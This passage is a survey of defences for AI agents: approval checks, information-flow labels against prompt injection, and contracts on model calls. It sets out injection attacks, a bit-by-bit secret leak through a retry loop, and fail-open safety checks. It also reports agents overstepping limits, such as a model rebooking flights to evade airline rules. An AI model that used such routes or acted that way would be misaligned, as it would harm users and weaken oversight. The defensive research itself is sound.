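Tan and colleagues wrote a coding agent called Nomo in ETAS and tested the part that decides which files to read. They ran ten scenarios in which handlers supplied the model's replies and the tools' results, so no live model took part. As expected, four scenarios completed normally and six were refused at the right point. They also gave the compiler six short programs. It accepted the two correct ones and rejected the four with planted errors, including both of the small edits above. A separate Python model of the order rules matched a direct check of their definitions in all 419,712 comparisons.

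These tests show that the implementation matches its design on cases the designers chose. They involve no attacker, and none of them recreates the goose incident. They also don't measure how often the compiler would reject useful programs or how well models write ETAS. The tests of TACIT were more informative in this respect because they used live models and public benchmarks. The ETAS theorems are more general than its tests, since they cover every program in the language's formal core. But neither the tests nor the theorems apply to an agent written in ordinary Python, which can call a library that writes a file without performing any request.

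One experiment did use live models. Two agents revised their own harnesses over five rounds, and the compiler had to recheck each version against fixed rules before it could run. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.9% on 256 financial questions and from 30% to 72% on 50 patent questions. The first financial harness had only eight lines, so there was plenty to improve. The gains suggest that fixed rules leave room for useful changes, but the scores measure the answers, not whether the rules ever stopped a dangerous revision.

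### Does the check change what the program does?

A developer might worry that an approval layer will interfere with the programs it permits. McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, proves that it need not. McCann takes any handler *h* and wraps it in a governing handler *G*(*h*), which treats each operation as follows:

1. It runs a series of checks, for example on permissions.
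2. If they all pass, it lets *h* perform the operation, records the event and returns *h*'s result unchanged.
3. If any check fails, it loops forever.

The safety theorem shows that, for every program and every *h*, no outside action happens before a check has passed. The transparency theorem shows that when every check passes, governance adds checks and records but doesn't change the program's result, its other outside actions, or their order. The proof checker Rocq verified both theorems.

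Transparency is unsurprising because step 2 doesn't change the result. It matters more that McCann's model assumes programs consist of pure calculation and explicit operations, so they can reach the outside world only through those operations. A companion paper, *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution*, builds these programs from calculation, model queries, memory and calls to other programs. It also extends the results to any governing handler that is safe and transparent and that treats equivalent handlers equivalently.

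The transparency theorem does not cover refusals or what an agent does after one. In the model, a refused program never finishes, but in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent learns of the refusal and can try another approach. The model also leaves out real-time constraints. For example, the fare may be gone if the employee takes an hour to approve the flight to Lisbon.

The safety theorem also doesn't require a good check, since a check that always passes would satisfy it. McCann's two papers define safety differently. In the first, one passed check can cover all later actions, much like a single `ask` in ETAS, while the companion paper requires a new check for each action. The governing handler does check every operation, but anyone relying on the theorem to guarantee human approval would want the second definition.

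McCann also concludes that this kind of governance "strictly subsumes" content filtering. This conclusion follows from defining safety as a check before each action, which a content filter doesn't provide. But a permitted email can still contain something a filter would have caught.

### What a guaranteed question is worth

Suppose the employee does see a question before every booking. This is meaningful oversight only if she would notice a bad one. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged twelve requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way that only earlier steps revealed. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

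| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People in the first group approved most of the unsafe requests because they had too little information. Fatigue can hardly explain it, since sessions lasted about twenty minutes. The last arrangement may not improve on the full log, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Effect handlers can help, because a handler receives the exact inputs and the trace supplies the log. But better prompts take longer to read, and even with the best one, people approved almost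 a quarter of the unsafe requests.

People also stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever that script contains.

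It is harder to show that habit causes the decline in attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code from AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper favours habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers with growing but rational trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That is doubtful, since a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also check less. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve when they are tired or short of time.

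Letting people set rules in advance means they can be asked less often, but in one study it did not make them stricter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but 35% also let it read private messages.

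Anthropic's classifier reduces the number of questions by answering most of them itself. In the company's tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because she had approved something similar before. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported that none of the 720 prompt injection attempts in a later test had succeeded against newer models in auto mode, though he remained cautious. That test covered planted instructions but not agents that overstep on their own.

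An order rule in ETAS can't distinguish a classifier from a person. If a developer replaces the employee with a classifier, `ask` still comes before `write` and the program still compiles. A rule meant to guarantee human oversight therefore needs a host that accepts only a person's answer. Such a rule should probably cover only a few operations with serious consequences.

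## Can a language keep secrets in and untrusted instructions out?

An order rule can ensure that someone approves a booking, but it does not track where data comes from or where it goes. Suppose the conference invitation contains an instruction for the travel assistant to email the employee's passport number to the organisers. The `Classified` container can stop this leak, but it deals only with secrecy. Information-flow control more generally labels data by secrecy or origin and restricts where that data may go, so it can also defend against prompt injection.

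### Labels and how they combine

The simplest scheme has two labels for secrecy and two for origin, and each piece of data carries one of each:

| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The employee's request | The conference invitation |
| Secret | Her passport number | A private message from someone outside the company |

Labels have an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". Public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted, because treating public data as secret, or trusted data as untrusted, does no harm. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, the lowest label that both may flow to. A draft email that contains the passport number and a sentence from the invitation is therefore both secret and untrusted. An ordered set of labels in which every pair has a join is called a lattice (strictly, a join-semilattice). Dorothy Denning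 proposed using lattices for this purpose in 1976.

A secrecy label can also list everyone who may read the data, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). The join of two such labels keeps only the names on both lists. If the employee, the airline and the hotel may read the passport number, and the employee, the airline and the manager may read the itinerary, then only the employee and the airline may read a document that contains both.

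The harness checks the labels whenever the agent calls a tool. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- An action with consequences, such as a booking, may go ahead only if the choice of action and its inputs depend on trusted data alone.
- Data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The passport email breaks both rules. If the harness enforced only the rule on recipients, the invitation could still make the assistant send emails, but none of them could contain the passport number.

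### Noninterference, and a leak that copies nothing

Noninterference is the property that changing secret or untrusted inputs cannot change outputs they are not allowed to influence. To state it formally, let *x* ~ₙ *y* mean that two inputs agree on all data whose label may flow to *n*. A deterministic program *P* has the property if, for every label *n*,

*x* ~ₙ *y* implies *P*(*x*) ~ₙ *P*(*y*).

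If *n* is "public", this means a different passport number would not change any public output. If *n* is "trusted", it means an attacker who rewrites the invitation cannot change anything labeled trusted, such as the account that receives a payment.

Following copies of a secret is not enough to guarantee this. In the next program, `refused` is a secret that records whether a country has refused the employee a visa:

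```
a = true
b = true
if refused then a = false
if a then b = false
if b then sendEmail(stranger, "hello")
```

Suppose a monitor follows the program as it runs. Whenever the program changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, the monitor labels that variable secret. It also blocks any email the program tries to send inside such a branch.

| | Visa refused | Visa not refused |
|---|---|---|
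| After the third line | `a` is false and secret | `a` is true and public |
| After the fourth line | `b` is true and public | `b` is false and public |
| Last line | The email goes out | No email |

`b` is public in both runs, so the monitor never intervenes, and the stranger learns about the visa from whether the email arrives. The monitor labels only what changes on the branch the program takes. When the visa was refused, the program skips the change to `b`, so the unchanged value of `b` reveals the secret.

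J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the same leak in CaMeL, the system that tracks data while an agent's program runs. A standard remedy is to stop the program as soon as it tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on secret data. In this example, the program would stop on the third line if the visa had been refused, and the stranger would get no email either way.

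Someone who can see that the program stopped still learns one bit. Most systems accept this leak, but it matters if an attacker can repeat it. CaMeL's checks ran inside an ordinary Python loop that retried failed attempts and had no tracking of its own. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this loop to extract a whole secret one bit at a time. This is a good reason to require, as Zhou and colleagues do, that the harness be written in the same language as the agent's code.

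### Judging text by its origin

Many defences against prompt injection try to recognise malicious text, and attackers respond by rewording it. Information-flow control labels text by its source instead of its wording, so an invitation written by an outsider is untrusted whether it contains a polite greeting or a hidden command.

Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a model's context influenced its answer. It is safest to assume that all of them did, so the answer gets the join of all their labels. Once the model has read the invitation, everything it produces is untrusted, and the harness has to refuse even the booking the employee wanted.

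Simon Willison suggested a way around this in 2023. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, makes this arrangement more flexible. If a tool returns data that would make the planner's conversation untrusted, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Suppose the employee asks for a flight to Lisbon if the invitation confirms her talk:

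1. The planner calls `readDocument`, and the harness stores the invitation as `#doc1`.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether `#doc1` confirms the talk, and requires a yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer.
4. The planner books a flight to Lisbon, a destination it took from the employee's request.

The answer comes from untrusted text, so strictly speaking the booking breaks the rule on trusted actions. But FIDES can include an answer's type in its label, so a policy can make an exception for a single yes-or-no answer. An attacker who controls the invitation can then decide whether the assistant books a flight, but can't choose the destination. The planner may also read the whole invitation, but it can then no longer take most actions with consequences.

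The theorem about FIDES establishes explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference because it considers only one sequence of steps at a time. Let *g* be the function that describes how such a sequence changes the stored data. If two starting states *d*₁ and *d*₂ agree on all public data, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must too. The theorem doesn't cover what an observer learns from which sequence the agent followed. The visa program satisfies explicit secrecy because the steps that send "hello" would send the same "hello" whatever the secret was. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because full noninterference would essentially forbid their kind of agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret.

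In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, and none succeeded with the checks on. However, the researchers had labelled as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks targets. A company has no list of future attacks, so it has to decide for itself which sources to trust.

### A language with conversations built in

FIDES builds the separation between planner and quarantined model into its harness. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small language, LLMbda, in which a programmer can write this separation and others like it. In simplified notation, a quarantined model takes one line:

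```
quarantine(question) = fork (clear; ask(question))
```

`ask` adds a question to the current conversation and returns the model's answer. `fork` saves the conversation, runs the code in brackets and then restores what it saved. `clear` empties the conversation. The model therefore sees only the question, which may include the invitation. Neither the question nor the invitation enters the main conversation, but the answer is still untrusted. Without `clear`, the forked conversation keeps the earlier messages. This is useful when an agent must process several documents under the same instructions without letting one influence the next.

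The model can also answer with code. LLMbda runs that code under the label of the conversation that produced it, so code the model writes after reading untrusted text can produce only untrusted results.

Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run further code. The usual definition doesn't fit because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so their version compares probabilities. The probabilities of the visible results can add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish, and a run that a check stops is counted as never finishing.

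Let *μ* and *ν* give the probability of each visible result for two inputs that differ only in data hidden from the observer. The theorem states that some *ω* exists that is at least as large as both *μ* and *ν* for every result and whose total is at most 1. For example:

| Visible result | *μ* | *ν* | Smallest possible *ω* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "No" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
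| Total | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

This pair only just passes. If *ν* gave "No" a probability of 0.6, *ω*'s probabilities would have to add up to 1.1, and the program would violate the property. Passing means that *μ* and *ν* could be the same distribution with different runs cut short. If every run finishes, they must be equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them, which is half the sum of the differences, is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the example, the distance and this average are both 0.15.

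The proof uses a second, imaginary interpreter that skips a computation as soon as its label is hidden from the observer and returns an empty value instead. Because this interpreter never uses hidden data, it behaves identically on the two inputs. It also gives every visible result at least as high a probability as the real interpreter, so its probabilities can serve as *ω*. The proof checker Lean verified the argument. The interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, so the theorem is about the actual program, not a simplified model.

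### Why every useful system needs exceptions

Complete noninterference would make the travel assistant nearly useless. The employee wants the invitation to determine the dates of her flight, so untrusted data has to influence a booking. Her manager may need to know whether her passport is still valid, so a fact derived from a secret has to reach someone who isn't allowed to read the passport. Relabelling untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement, and relabelling secret data as public is called declassification.

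In LLMbda, a program endorses data with an explicit `endorse` instruction, which a reviewer can find by searching the code. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement weakens only the guarantee about origin, so it can't leak a secret. An attacker also can't make data trusted by injecting code that contains `endorse`, because the result of an endorsement is never more trusted than the context in which it runs, and code from untrusted text runs in an untrusted context.

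There is a gap if the agent endorses an attacker's text and then generates code from it, because that code runs as trusted and can endorse more. Garby and colleagues suggest a stricter version that marks every endorsed value and refuses to endorse it again. Another version accepts only values from a fixed list. If the list contained eight conference cities, an attacker could send the employee to any of the eight but nowhere else, and that choice conveys at most three bits.

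An LLMbda agent was tested on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks per task and three runs of each attack on each of three models. Attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's program endorsed the contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one if the user has told the agent to pay whatever bill is in the file.

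The labels mattered in at most 423 of the 1,296 runs. In the other 873, the attack needed an action that the agent's program would not have contained even without the labels, because the model wrote the program before seeing any outside data.

Endorsement made the agent more useful. Without it, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. These differences are uncertain because there were only 16 tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5% with its checks on, but the comparison somewhat favors LLMbda, because its agent enforced only some of CaMeL's rules and was allowed to endorse.

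The planning model also decided what to endorse before reading any outside data, so attackers could not use that data to influence the decision. But nothing prevents a careless planner from endorsing everything.

### What happens if the attacker wins

Zhou and colleagues took their labels from LIO, an existing Haskell library. Every computation in LIO has a current label that rises as the computation reads data. If an agent fetches a web page, its label records that the page's site has influenced it, and LIO blocks any later action that requires the user's authority. The function `toLabeled` runs a sub-agent separately and returns its answer in a sealed container, so the parent's label doesn't rise. Unlike a quarantined model, this sub-agent can use tools, within the limits of its label. LIO checks labels at run time, and the Haskell type prevents the agent's program from bypassing those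 checks.

The evaluation used AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, which give 105 combinations of task and attack. All four models resisted all the ordinary attacks even with the policies switched off, so these results can't show whether the policies help. Zhou and colleagues note that a stronger attacker, OpenAI's automated GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

They therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing the attack, the harness deleted the sub-agent's real task and left the attacker's text as its only instruction. Each model went through the 105 combinations seven times, for 735 runs with policies and 735 without:

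| Model | Attacks resisted: with policies / without | Tasks completed: with policies / without |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 / 425 | 351 / 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 / 460 | 312 / 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 / 621 | 338 / 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 / 540 | 294 / 494 |

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 29 of the runs with policies as successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues checked each by hand and found that the agent had only opened a fixed web address, which leaked nothing.

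The simulation shows that the protection doesn't depend on the model's ability to recognise an attack, but it can't show how often a real attacker would gain this much control. The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%. Even without attacks, the models completed 14 to 18 of the 21 tasks with the policies off, but only 8 to 10 with them on. Many companies would hesitate to lose that many completed tasks to stop attacks that their model already seems to resist.

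### Asking only when the labels cannot settle it

Some of this loss disappears if the harness asks a person about a blocked action instead of refusing it. The labels then determine which actions need a person's approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main benefit of information-flow control is fewer requests for approval, and that earlier tests did not show this because they counted only completed tasks.

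Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and rules. Before it reads an untrusted document, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the document, or read it without endorsement and ask for approval of each later action that breaks a rule. If the document is a to-do list with ten items that each require an action that breaks a rule, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. If no later action would break a rule, the planner doesn't need to ask for endorsement.

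Prudentia doesn't offer declassification in the same way. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether a secret may be revealed depends heavily on the situation, so a person should judge each disclosure separately.

On AgentDojo with the model o4-mini, the number of approvals fell from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2 with Prudentia, while the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every action with consequences. These figures assume that people always answer correctly, which is optimistic given how often volunteers approve unsafe requests. A mistake also does more harm when one answer covers ten actions, because a user who endorses a to-do list without noticing a planted item approves that item too.

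*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the shell, the command line through which agents run other programs. Odersky and colleagues' compiler could not check what those programs do. FlowSh watches them run, records which files they open and which sites they contact, and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them and blocks forbidden network requests before they are sent. The labels stay attached to the files, so an agent can't remove a secret's label by saving the secret and reading it again the next day.

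They tested this with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks. The baseline was a permissive system that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe:

| | Office tasks: baseline / FlowSh | Terminal-Bench: baseline / FlowSh |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 / 1.2 | 9.7 / 0.4 |
| Tasks completed with a perfect approver | 96.1% / 88.2% | 77.5% / 67.8% |
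| Tasks completed with no approver | 94.1% / 58.8% | 77.9% / 61.8% |

With no approver, FlowSh stopped all 40 attacks on the office tasks, even though the simulated attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the attack. Under the baseline, all 51 attacks succeeded.

Without an approver, FlowSh completed only 6 of 27 runs of office tasks that combined private data with untrusted text, and all 24 runs of the other office tasks. The travel assistant faces the same difficulty because it needs both a stranger's invitation and a passport. Labels can spare people most approval requests in routine programming, but an assistant that handles private correspondence will probably still need to ask.

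### Whose instructions count

Origin labels help an agent act for the people responsible for it rather than for whoever wrote the documents it reads. They also make this behavior easier to specify, because one rule covers every wording of an injection, including those nobody has thought of yet.

But the labels don't show whether an instruction is good or whether the agent has understood it. Claude Opus 4.5 was trying to help customers when it cancelled and rebooked flights to get around an airline's rules, and labeling their requests as trusted would have allowed every step. In a milder case from Costa and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious by its size and changed the password without reading the payment's untrusted description. The policy permitted the change because the agent had used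 only trusted data. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover hallucinations or misread tasks.

Origin labels also depend on the planner acting in good faith. If a model that has read only trusted data decides by itself to do something harmful, the decision is still labeled trusted. Secrecy labels can be stricter, because a rule about who may read the passport number applies whatever the model's reasons for sending it. But both Prudentia and FlowSh let data leave if either the recipient may read it or the decision to send it was trusted, so a planner that has read nothing untrusted can send a secret to anyone.

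Kim and colleagues note that removing this exception would also catch leaks caused by the model's own mistakes or by pressure to reach a goal, though people would have to approve more harmless actions. A company worried only about outside attackers has little reason to accept the extra approval requests, but one that is unsure of the model itself should probably accept them, at least for its most sensitive data.

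## What can contracts between a program and a model enforce?

Labels track where data came from, but not whether an agent used it correctly. The travel assistant could take both dates from the employee's own request, which is trusted, and still book a return flight that leaves before the outbound one. To catch this error, the program has to state what counts as a correct booking. It can do so with a contract, which sets conditions that a caller and a component must each meet. The program checks these conditions when the two interact.

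Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, describes the method as it works in Eiffel, a language with contracts built in. In an invented language, the booking function might have this contract:

```
bookFlight(trip, budget) -> receipt
  requires   trip.return > trip.departure
  ensures    receipt.trip = trip
             receipt.price <= budget
             bookings = old bookings + 1

invariant    spent = sum of all receipts
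```

`requires` introduces the precondition, which the caller must make true before the call. `ensures` introduces the postcondition, which the function must make true before it returns. `old bookings` is the number of bookings before the call, so the last condition rules out booking the trip twice. The invariant applies to the employee's whole travel account. It must hold when the program creates the account and after every operation on it, though an operation may break it while running.

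Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* compares a contract to an airline ticket. The passenger has to pay and arrive on time, and the airline has to get her to Chicago unless she is late. Similarly, `bookFlight` does not have to meet its postcondition if the caller supplies impossible dates. The bug is in the caller if the precondition fails, and in the function if the precondition held but the postcondition fails.

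Meyer argues that each condition should be the responsibility of one party. He opposes the common advice to check everything everywhere because redundant checks make programs more complex and therefore less reliable. He also treats delegation as subcontracting, so a replacement for `bookFlight` may require less of its callers or guarantee more, but it may not require more or guarantee less. For example, a sub-agent that takes over bookings could guarantee refundable fares, but it couldn't start requiring a frequent-flyer number that existing callers don't supply.

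### Who is at fault

Blame is the rule that identifies which party broke a contract. Its practical purpose, as Lazarek, King and colleagues (2020), in *Does blame shifting work?*, describe it, is to narrow down the code that a programmer has to search for the bug. This is harder when a program passes one function to another. Suppose the code that plans a hotel stay receives a function that looks up prices:

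```
planStay : (nights > 0 -> price >= 0) -> total >= 0
```

The part in brackets is the price function, which takes a number of nights and returns a price. `planStay` uses it to work out a total.

No algorithm can establish for every such function that it never returns a negative price, so the program can't check this condition when `planStay` receives the function. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, solve the problem by delaying the check until the program calls the price function, when there are actual numbers to test. To assign blame, their checker uses the number of arrows that each condition stands to the left of:

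| Condition | Number of arrows | Who supplies the value and takes the blame |
|---|---|---|
| `nights > 0` | 2 | `planStay` |
| `price >= 0` | 1 | The caller, who provided the price function |
| `total >= 0` | 0 | `planStay` |

An even number means the function is responsible, and an odd number means its caller is. If `planStay` calls the price function with zero nights, `planStay` is to blame, even though the failure appears at the start of the price function.

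The failure can also appear long after the mistake. In Findler and Felleisen's example, plug-ins for a programming environment supply functions that build settings panels, but the environment calls them only when the user opens the settings. The checker therefore has to record who supplied each function. It would have to do the same for an email filter that an agent writes today and the harness runs next week.

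In programs that mix typed and untyped code, a theorem even rules out the typed side as the culprit. But a call to a model has more possible culprits than two pieces of code:

| Culprit | What would count as its fault | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The request stated the condition and the reply broke it | The provider, by retraining. The developer can only switch models or add checks |
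| Prompt | The request left the condition out, or mixed untrusted text with instructions | Whoever wrote the prompt |
| Tool | A correct call got a result that broke the tool's postcondition | Whoever maintains the tool |
| Harness | It acted on a reply without making a necessary check | The developer |

The table omits the user because it wouldn't make sense to blame her for breaking a software contract. Eiffel Software restricts contracts to relations between software modules and treats a person's mistaken input as an ordinary case for the program to handle.

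### Three levels of assurance

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to the places where programs call models. A contract is usually written {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if *P* holds before command *C* runs, *Q* holds afterwards. For a model call, *C* is *M*(*π*(*x*)), where the prompt template *π* turns the program's data *x* into a request and the model *M* answers it. A programmer can often show that *Q* follows from ordinary code, but with a model, *Q* is certain only if the surrounding program checks it.

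Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance. For the condition that the part of the assistant that reads invitations must never send email, they would be:

| Level | What the developer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Tells the model not to send email | The model makes a mistake, or the invitation tells it otherwise |
| Code-checked | Has the harness reject any `sendEmail` call from this part | The check has a bug |
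| Capability-bound | Never gives this part the `sendEmail` tool | It can't, unless another tool can also send email |

### What 40 real systems check

The researchers examined 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and goose, with 13.4 million lines of code between them. They found 496 places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. The replies contained 917 separate outputs, and 48% of these either determined which operations ran next or ran as code themselves. In 73% of those cases, no person saw the output before it took effect.

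For example, the research system STORM tells a model to screen the topics that users enter and answer either "Yes." or "No." The code rejects a topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval.

Reading the code shows which checks exist, but a missing check leaves no trace there. Weng and colleagues therefore used four AI agents with different views of each call:

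1. The first read the code and described what the call had to achieve, without describing how the code did it.
2. The second saw only this description and derived the contract the call needed. It could include a condition only if something could go wrong without it, it rejected no legitimate reply, and no other condition already covered it.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the conditions the program enforced.
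4. The fourth compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers made 17,428 judgments to check the agents' work, and reviewed the expected contracts without seeing the code. The first agent is the weak point because it read the code and could have passed on the programmers' assumptions. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this reason, but leaving them out changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point.

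The programs did not fully meet 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions. Most of these failures were incomplete checks, which covered only some values or some paths through the code. Although 82% of the calls had code checks before and after them, only 26 of 492, or 5.3%, met their whole contract. This is a strict measure, since a typical contract had four conditions and one incomplete check was enough to fail it. If programs met each condition independently 37% of the time, only about 2% of such contracts would pass.

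The programs were better at checking a reply's form than its meaning. They often tested whether a reply was readable, but not whether the model was allowed to choose the action it proposed. Some checks also allowed an action when the check itself failed. For example, Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the call. Later safeguards would block the call if they received an error, but they receive an approval instead.

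About 22% of the conditions the programs imposed appeared only in prompts. These included 268 simple ones, such as limits on list length, that code could have checked. Where a condition needed a capability limit, only 25% of the programs' implementations had one.

Most of the gaps were harmless, however:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Expected conditions not fully met | 1,697 |
| Of these, technically exploitable | 290 |
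| Of these, meeting the condition would block or narrow the attack | 114 |
| Separate faults behind those 114 | 60 |
| Faults that the researchers triggered | 38 |
| Triggered faults where a patch stopped the original failure | 38 |
| Triggered faults that a patch closed completely | 23 |

The patches were between 1 and 366 lines long. Most of the 15 partial fixes needed a judgement about meaning or a stronger barrier around the code than a patch could add. The tests used one model and up to ten phrasings of each attack, so they show these failures can happen but not how often. Some of these failures happened without an attacker. For example, in all five test runs, the agent JARVIS chose a tool that nobody had offered it.

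The researchers couldn't trigger 22 of the faults, 15 of them because the model or the service running it refused to produce the harmful output. That protection could disappear if a developer switches to another model.

### Contracts that cover a whole run

A contract on a single call can't express a rule about earlier or later actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that applies contracts to the whole trace of tool calls. Each contract has an assumption *A* about the agent's environment and a guarantee *G* that the agent has to meet only if *A* holds. ETAS also checks the order of actions, but assume-guarantee contracts can also separate the agent's failures from those of its tools.

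Suppose the contract assumes that the booking tool returns receipts for the right dates. It guarantees that the assistant books only after approval and emails the manager afterwards. ContrAgent gives one of three verdicts on the trace so far:

| Verdict | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | Every possible continuation violates *A* | The receipt has the wrong dates |
| FAIL | *A* can still hold, but every continuation violates *G* | The assistant booked without approval |
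| ACTIVE | Neither of these is settled | The assistant booked with approval but has not yet emailed the manager |

If the run ends before the assistant sends the email, ACTIVE becomes FAIL. During a run, ContrAgent checks a proposed call before the tool executes it. If the call breaks a rule, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

Under these definitions, a later fault by the tool excuses an earlier one by the agent. If the assistant books without approval and the tool then returns the wrong dates, the final verdict on the recorded run is IDLE. An investigator would therefore need the verdict after each step as well as the final one.

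Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven fields, some of which the written procedures forbid. All four versions used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| How the agent got the rules | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% | None |
| In the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
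| A second model judged each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. The contracts had an advantage because Xiao and colleagues built them from the same procedures that the benchmark scores. But the contracts caught only 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. Almost all the misses were violations that no contract covered.

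Contracts can also reveal violations in tasks that a model completes successfully, but they don't show how serious those violations are. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field. When success also required breaking no rules, the figure fell to zero in every field. Most of that drop came from a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were between 19% and 59%.

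### Contracts for money and time

Resource limits avoid most arguments about meaning, because a harness can simply count. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, start from an incident in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and contributed to a $47,000 bill. Their contracts list an agent's inputs, outputs, tools, resources, time limit, success criteria and reasons for stopping. When an agent delegates work, the budgets of its sub-agents may not add up to more than its own:

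*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

On 70 programming problems, agents with contracts used an average of 3,461 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), compared with 34,606 for agents without them. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without contracts, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents with contracts were also limited to three rounds of revision instead of six, which accounts for part of the reduction in token use.

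These limits are inexact because the harness can count a call's tokens only after the call ends. It can prevent the next call, but it can't stop a current call that is using too many tokens. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness stopped it. Ye and Tan report no violations of the budget rule in 50 trials because the rule they checked concerns the budgets handed out, not the tokens used. Limits like these are a good defence against runaway agents, but the travel assistant could still book the wrong flight within its token limit.

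### Where the analogy breaks down

Design by contract assumes that a component's code determines its behaviour, so a violation reveals a bug that a programmer can fix. Meyer therefore treats run-time checks mainly as a debugging aid, which developers can switch off for software they trust.

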